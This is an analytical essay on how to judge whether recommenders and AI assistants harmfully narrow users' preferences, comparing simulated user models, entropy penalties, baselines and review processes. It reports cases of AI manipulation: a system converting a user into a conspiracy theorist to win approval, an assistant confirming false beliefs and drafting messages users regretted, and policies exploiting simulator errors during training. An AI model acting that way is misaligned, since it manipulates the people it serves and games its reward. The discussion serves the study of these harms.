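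Even a user model that included all the facts would not settle what counts as harm. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a system that can either show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system stops. He wants to see them whenever he is a conspiracy theorist and never otherwise. A system trained to maximise his satisfaction at each moment will convert him, because his approval at every later step outweighs one bad experience at the start.

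Most people would side with the normal Bob. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. For example, the system might nag a man who hates exercise into running, and he might come to love it. They conclude that it may sometimes be impossible to identify the right standard from the formal model alone. Their analysis assumes the developer already knows how people change and what they want at every stage, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of data.

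But the two kinds of assumption are not completely separate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals to identity and values, and that these can conflict. A user model that stores only each genre's share of a person's listening captures little beyond momentary wants. If the listener's folk share rises because she has taken up the fiddle, her wants have narrowed to serve a goal that the model does not record. So the developer is already judging what matters when choosing what the user model stores.

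### The same feed under two user models

The listener in the earlier example has preferences of 60% for topic A and 40% for topic B. One service shows her only A. Another shows her a mixture that averages 60% A and 40% B. Her engagement with an item equals her preference for its topic, so at the start an A item scores 0.6 and the mixture averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. Each service runs for ten steps, and the penalty is 10 times the fall in her preference entropy over the run.

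| | Only topic A | Mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure: engagement | 7.39 | 5.20 |
| Mere exposure: penalty | 2.69 | 0 |
| Mere exposure: score | 4.70 | 5.20 |
| Adaptation to the starting point: score | 6.00 | 5.20 |

Under mere exposure, with a rate of 0.1, the single-topic feed makes her fonder of A. This raises her engagement but lowers her entropy, and the penalty is large enough that the mixed feed scores higher. Under adaptation, her preferences don't change, so neither feed is penalized and the single-topic feed scores higher. A developer who assumes mere exposure will therefore train the service to mix topics, while one who assumes adaptation will train it to show only A, even if both care equally about breadth.

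Changing the weight can also reverse the result. Under mere exposure, the mixed feed scores higher only if the weight is above about 8.2. At a weight of 5, the single-topic feed scores 6.05 and the mixed feed scores 5.20, although the developer accepts that the single-topic feed narrows the listener. No fact about the listener determines whether the weight should be 5 or 10.

### Using several user models at once

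Testing each feed on both user models helps when both lead to the same conclusion. A feed of only topic B would score 4.49 under mere exposure and 4.00 under adaptation. It does worse than the mixed feed either way, so the developer can reject it without deciding which rule is right.

When the user models rank the feeds differently, the developer needs a rule for combining their results, and different rules lead to different choices. A cautious developer might choose the feed with the best worst-case score, which is the mixed feed, at 5.20 against 4.70 for the single-topic feed. Another might minimise regret, which is how far a feed falls short of the best feed under the same user model. This developer would pick the single-topic feed, because it falls short by 0.50 under mere exposure, while the mixed feed falls short by 0.80 under adaptation.

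A third developer might average the scores, weighting each by how likely its rule seems. The mixed feed then wins only if the mere exposure rule has a probability above about 62%. This is reasonable if there is evidence for the probability. Without evidence, the result still depends on the author's opinion, now about the probability instead of the rule.

Adding a single user model can also change which feed minimises the largest regret. Suppose the developer adds users who tire of what they see, so that each topic loses preference to the other at a rate that depends on its share of the feed. With these users, the single-topic feed scores 2.31 and the mixed feed 5.06. The single-topic feed's largest regret rises to 2.75, and the mixed feed now minimises the largest regret. Raising the penalty weight to 12 with the original two models also gives this result. Someone has to decide which user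 models are plausible enough to include.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A policy passes only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This avoids choosing between the normal Bob and the conspiracy theorist, but the only policy that passes in Bob's case is to leave him alone. They acknowledge that the rule is often this conservative, and say that if no useful policy passes, developers may need to consider whether to build the system at all.

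Even this rule depends on the user model, because the model's transition rule determines which selves are possible and therefore whose ratings count. Suppose the listener has the mixed feed now and the service is considering showing her only A. Under adaptation, her present self is the only possible one, and it gets 6.00 from the new feed and 5.20 from the old, so the change passes. Under mere exposure, ten steps of topic B would have reduced her preference for A to 21%. That self would get 2.1 from the new feed and 4.4 from the old, so the change fails.

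### Penalising exposure instead

The developer could ignore changes in preferences and penalise a narrow feed directly. In the example, the single-topic feed has an exposure entropy of 0 and the mixed feed has 0.673. If the penalty is 10 times the amount by which a feed falls below 0.673, the single-topic feed scores 0.66 under mere exposure and −0.73 under adaptation. The mixed feed scores 5.20 under both, so which feed scores higher no longer depends on which rule is right. Developers can also check exposure in a live service's records, which they can't do with preferences.

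This has the drawback of treating every chosen speciality as a harm. A medical student who wants only cardiology lectures before an exam gets the same penalty as someone whose feed has drifted to cardiology by itself. The developer could exempt topics that users ask for, but a request doesn't always show that someone wants a narrow answer. In Leung and Urminsky's search studies, people often unintentionally typed queries that leaned towards what they already believed.

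Some users may also object to the remedy for narrowing. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that tries to influence its users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, while others worried about bias, which they described as Western, left-wing or right-wing. A service that quietly adds jazz to a folk fan's feed to keep her tastes broad is also influencing her. It is unclear whether the other 82% would accept this, because people who didn't raise the subject may not have had a view.

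An exposure penalty is still easier to defend than one based on simulated tastes. It relies only on the modest claim that a service shouldn't hide most of its catalogue from people who haven't asked it to. The developer has to choose the categories and the minimum, but anyone can inspect both choices without understanding the simulator.

### Learning the rule from data

If developers can learn from data how people's preferences change, they don't have to write a rule by hand. Some rules make predictions that a company could test on its own service. Curmei and colleagues found that simulated users' ratings stay fairly steady under mere exposure, even as the recommended items change, but swing up and down under operant conditioning. Regular swings in real users' ratings would be a reason to take operant conditioning seriously, though Curmei and colleagues did not run this test.

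With language-model users, there may be no equation to fit, and an ordinary sentence in the prompt can contain an assumption about people. Feng and colleagues instructed the passive users in their simulation to believe that the recommended items would match their tastes. Some people may believe this, but the assumption is an empirical claim that a developer should test like any other.

Suppose the data convinced everyone that the listener follows mere exposure at a rate of 0.1. The developer would then know that the single-topic feed takes her to 86% for topic A. This would answer the factual part of the objection, because nobody could make the feed look harmless by choosing a convenient rule. The weight of the penalty and the standard of comparison would still be open.

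### Which preferences should be the standard

The choice of standard can reverse the result even when the transition rule is certain. In the table below, the listener's preferences change through mere exposure, and the penalty is 10 times the amount by which their final entropy falls below the standard's.

| Standard | Score for only topic A | Score for the mixed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her starting preferences | 4.70 | 5.20 |
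| A random feed from a catalogue that is half A | 4.53 | 5.02 |
| A random feed from a catalogue that is 90% A | 6.37 | 5.20 |
| An ideal recommender that always shows her favourite topic | 7.39 | 5.20 |

**Starting preferences** have the advantage that the system under test didn't create them. The usual complaint is that this standard holds people to the preferences they already have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself. The complaint applies less to a penalty on lost breadth, which doesn't penalize a system for broadening someone's preferences. But such a penalty doesn't protect a listener who was already at 90% folk when the test began, perhaps because of an earlier version of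 the same service.

Trying to satisfy someone's starting preferences can also change that person for the worse. In an example that Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that followed his ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he was.

Comparing a recommender with a random feed allows for the fact that tastes change anyway. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a random feed to stand in for a person who could take in the whole catalogue, but it is a poor substitute when the catalogue is lopsided. Such a person could find the 10% of items about topic B and spend all her time on them. A random feed would show her mostly topic A, so her preferences would narrow towards A and the single-topic service would look acceptable by comparison. A company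 could make its recommender look better on this standard by adding more of what is already popular to its catalogue.

If the standard is **an ideal recommender**, a system that behaves exactly like it receives no penalty, so the single-topic feed in the example receives none even though the user's tastes narrow sharply. This standard is suitable for testing whether a system misjudges its users, but not for testing whether serving their tastes accurately has narrowed those tastes.

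Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline, which they suggest choosing to suit the context. For an educational system, the baseline might be a human tutor, while elsewhere it might be as little intervention as possible. They warn that a baseline of no intervention fails when a person's course already includes something harmful, such as addiction.

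Their formula compares average preferences, so it would need adjusting before it could be used on narrowing. Suppose a system is equally likely to turn a listener into a pure folk fan or a pure jazz fan. Her average preference is half folk and half jazz, the same as if she had kept liking both equally, so the measured influence is zero. Batista and Griffiths' averages hid the effect of an agreeable chatbot in the same way.

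### Asking the user afterwards

It seems natural to let the person decide whether a change was harmful by asking her later whether she is glad of it. Kanwal and Tran include a version of this standard, in which a system must not leave people wishing things had gone differently. Its advantages are that people often understand an experience better afterwards, and that the person affected decides instead of the developer.

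But the system may have produced the approval. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call an objective that counts only a person's final preferences a "carte blanche" for influence, because it gives her earlier views no weight. In the two-topic example, the listener who has had ten steps of topic A would rate them at 8.6 in total, while with her original preferences she would have rated them at 6.0. The whole increase comes from the narrowing that the test is meant to detect.

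Real conversations suggest that this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief during the conversation, such as a conspiracy theory the assistant had confirmed. Most of these users still held the belief, even though some had ended relationships or lost money because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the assistant had written for them. They often regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

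Ratings followed the same pattern. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs that the user had adopted a false belief got more approval than average, and those with signs of an unwanted action got less. Part of this difference comes from the classifier, which counted regret as a sign of an unwanted action. The researchers also couldn't see regret that came after the conversation ended. Still, a standard based on the user's later judgement would probably count the regretted message as harm and miss the false belief. That is a serious weakness in a test for narrowing, since people who are no longer willing to reconsider a belief are unlikely to complain about it.

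A developer can check factual beliefs against a standard outside the person, but no such standard exists for whether someone should like folk music. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase the errors in the beliefs that someone's preferences depend on, and they limit this to matters of fact.

A simulator also can't show whether people would later approve of how their preferences changed. A simulated listener's approval follows from the rules written into the user model, so asking her only tests that model again. A developer has to ask real people, preferably including some whose feeds came from the other policy and some who have spent time away from the service. If people from every group see both feeds and prefer the same one, their agreement is harder to attribute to the system's influence.

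### How the change came about

Some philosophers try to avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences by looking at how the change happened. On this view, a change is legitimate if the person had a real part in it and could have slowed or stopped it. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* describes how an AI system can go wrong by either causing illegitimate changes in people's values or preventing legitimate ones.

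The second danger concerns the penalty itself. The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can rationally work towards valuing something they don't yet fully appreciate. For example, someone might take a music class because she senses that there is more to classical music than she can hear. If she becomes absorbed in the music and drops her other interests, her preference entropy falls, so a penalty on lost breadth would discourage a service from helping her.

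The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't fully assess an experience that will change what they care about, because they don't yet have the preferences it will give them. This is a reason to doubt that either the earlier or the later self should have the final say. Defenders of the procedural approach can accept this, because they can object to manipulation without deciding whether folk is better than jazz. That is a considerable advantage for a company with millions of users who disagree about such things.

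Critics can reply that most changes of taste aren't deliberate. People pick up their friends' music, or come to like the food in a new city, and few would call this illegitimate. Society also shapes preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran point to moral education and to public health campaigns against smoking, which many people regard as legitimate even though they don't simply follow what their audience already wants. Recommenders fall in the middle. Nobody forces the listener to keep the app open, but the company chose what to show her for its own reasons, and she may not have noticed her taste changing.

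*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a technical study of people whose moral judgements change over time, similarly argues that whether a system should follow a change depends on the mechanism behind it. Changing your mind after considering all the information is different from changing it after overlooking some. Entropy doesn't capture this difference, because it falls by the same amount whether the listener chose to specialise or the feed ignored everything else she tried.

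But a developer can measure some parts of the process directly. Halfway through a run, the simulated listener could ask for less folk, and the developer could count the steps until her feed changes and check whether it drifts back. The developer could also record whether the service offered alternatives and whether the listener could see why it was showing her folk. These tests depend mainly on how the system behaves and much less on the transition rule, so they avoid a large part of the original objection. A service that keeps playing just as much folk after she asks for less is at fault on almost any view of legitimate change, though the tests don't establish that a change is good.

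### Ranking, review and reward

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the result. Winecoff and colleagues contrast two models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to assess a proposed dam, and calibrated it with measurements from the real bay. Tests on the model indicated that the dam would not improve the water supply and would do great ecological damage. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhood segregation is far less realistic, but it doesn't need to resemble a real city to show that a single preference about one's neighbours is enough to produce segregation. Most simulations of filter bubbles are closer to Schelling's model, but developers making decisions about a real service need something closer to the model of the bay.

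To rank candidate systems, the simulator must get their order right, but not the size of the harm, so errors that affect all the candidates equally don't matter. The table shows what can go wrong, using 2022 results from Carroll and colleagues. It compares the true scores of their four policies that planned ahead with the learned model's estimates.

| Policy | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|
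| Penalty, trained on the true users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |
| No penalty, trained on the true users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |

The learned model correctly placed both penalised policies far above the others, but it reversed their order, putting first the one that had trained on the learned model itself. Developers should therefore treat close scores as ties, and be suspicious when a candidate has trained on the simulator that is ranking it. Before relying on a ranking, they should check that it holds under every plausible transition rule and standard, and that the simulator would have ranked some past releases correctly. In the two-topic example, they could safely rank the mixed feed above a feed of only B, but should report that they can't rank it against a feed of only A.

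**Triggering a review or a limited trial** needs the least evidence, because a false alarm wastes some time, while a missed harm may affect millions of people. Carroll and colleagues propose this use when they say developers should flag unusual preference changes for further investigation. Developers can reasonably use the most pessimistic plausible user model here. They mainly have to show that the test flags policies built to cause narrowing and doesn't flag most ordinary ones.

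Suppose 5 of 100 proposed releases would narrow people, and the simulator flags 4 of them along with 19 harmless ones. Reviewing those 23 to find the 4 bad ones is a good use of a few people's time, but training all 23 to avoid the flagged behaviour would make the 19 harmless ones worse for no benefit.

A review also lets people make the value judgement openly. Reviewers can examine what changed, how it changed and whether users had asked for it, and they can consult users. A trial could then address the facts by giving some volunteers a randomly varied feed for a few weeks, then offering everyone the same varied list. This would help distinguish mere exposure from adaptation. A short trial would miss slow changes, so the company would have to keep measuring after release.

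Using the simulator in the training reward requires the most evidence. When the simulator only ranks candidates, its errors affect each candidate once, but training searches for policies that score well and will find errors that raise their scores. For example, if a high activity setting makes simulated users keep browsing pages of poor matches, which is the kind of error Kim and colleagues tested for, training can produce a policy that serves poor matches to active people. Nobody has to review each of these adjustments, and a problem may spread throughout the policy before it is visible.

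*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a simulated user's predicted engagement as the reward for training a recommender. To test whether the simulator responds to changed preferences, the researchers altered the histories of users who strongly liked a category, for example by turning five-star ratings into one-star ratings. The predicted engagement changed accordingly. This shows that the simulator uses the history it receives, but not that a real person's tastes would change in the same way after months with a new policy. The researchers attribute 48% of the simulator's errors to randomness in people's choices or to circumstances it can't observe, and describe it as a useful proxy for training, not an oracle.

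To justify a penalty on simulated changes in preferences, a developer would need experiments showing that real people's preferences change as the transition rule predicts, under feeds similar to those the new policy will produce. The trained policy would also have to do well on user models that weren't used in training. The developer would also need to defend the penalty's standard and weight on grounds independent of the simulator, preferably including what users say they want. Requiring a minimum variety in exposure needs less justification, because it doesn't depend on predicting how tastes change, though its effect on people still needs testing.

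Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should increase with a system's influence. For a gym playlist generator, a variety minimum and occasional reviews could reasonably be enough. An assistant that remembers its users for years and advises them on health, politics and relationships could do much more harm by narrowing them. But a badly chosen penalty could also do more harm in such an assistant, because it would shape the advice users get every day.
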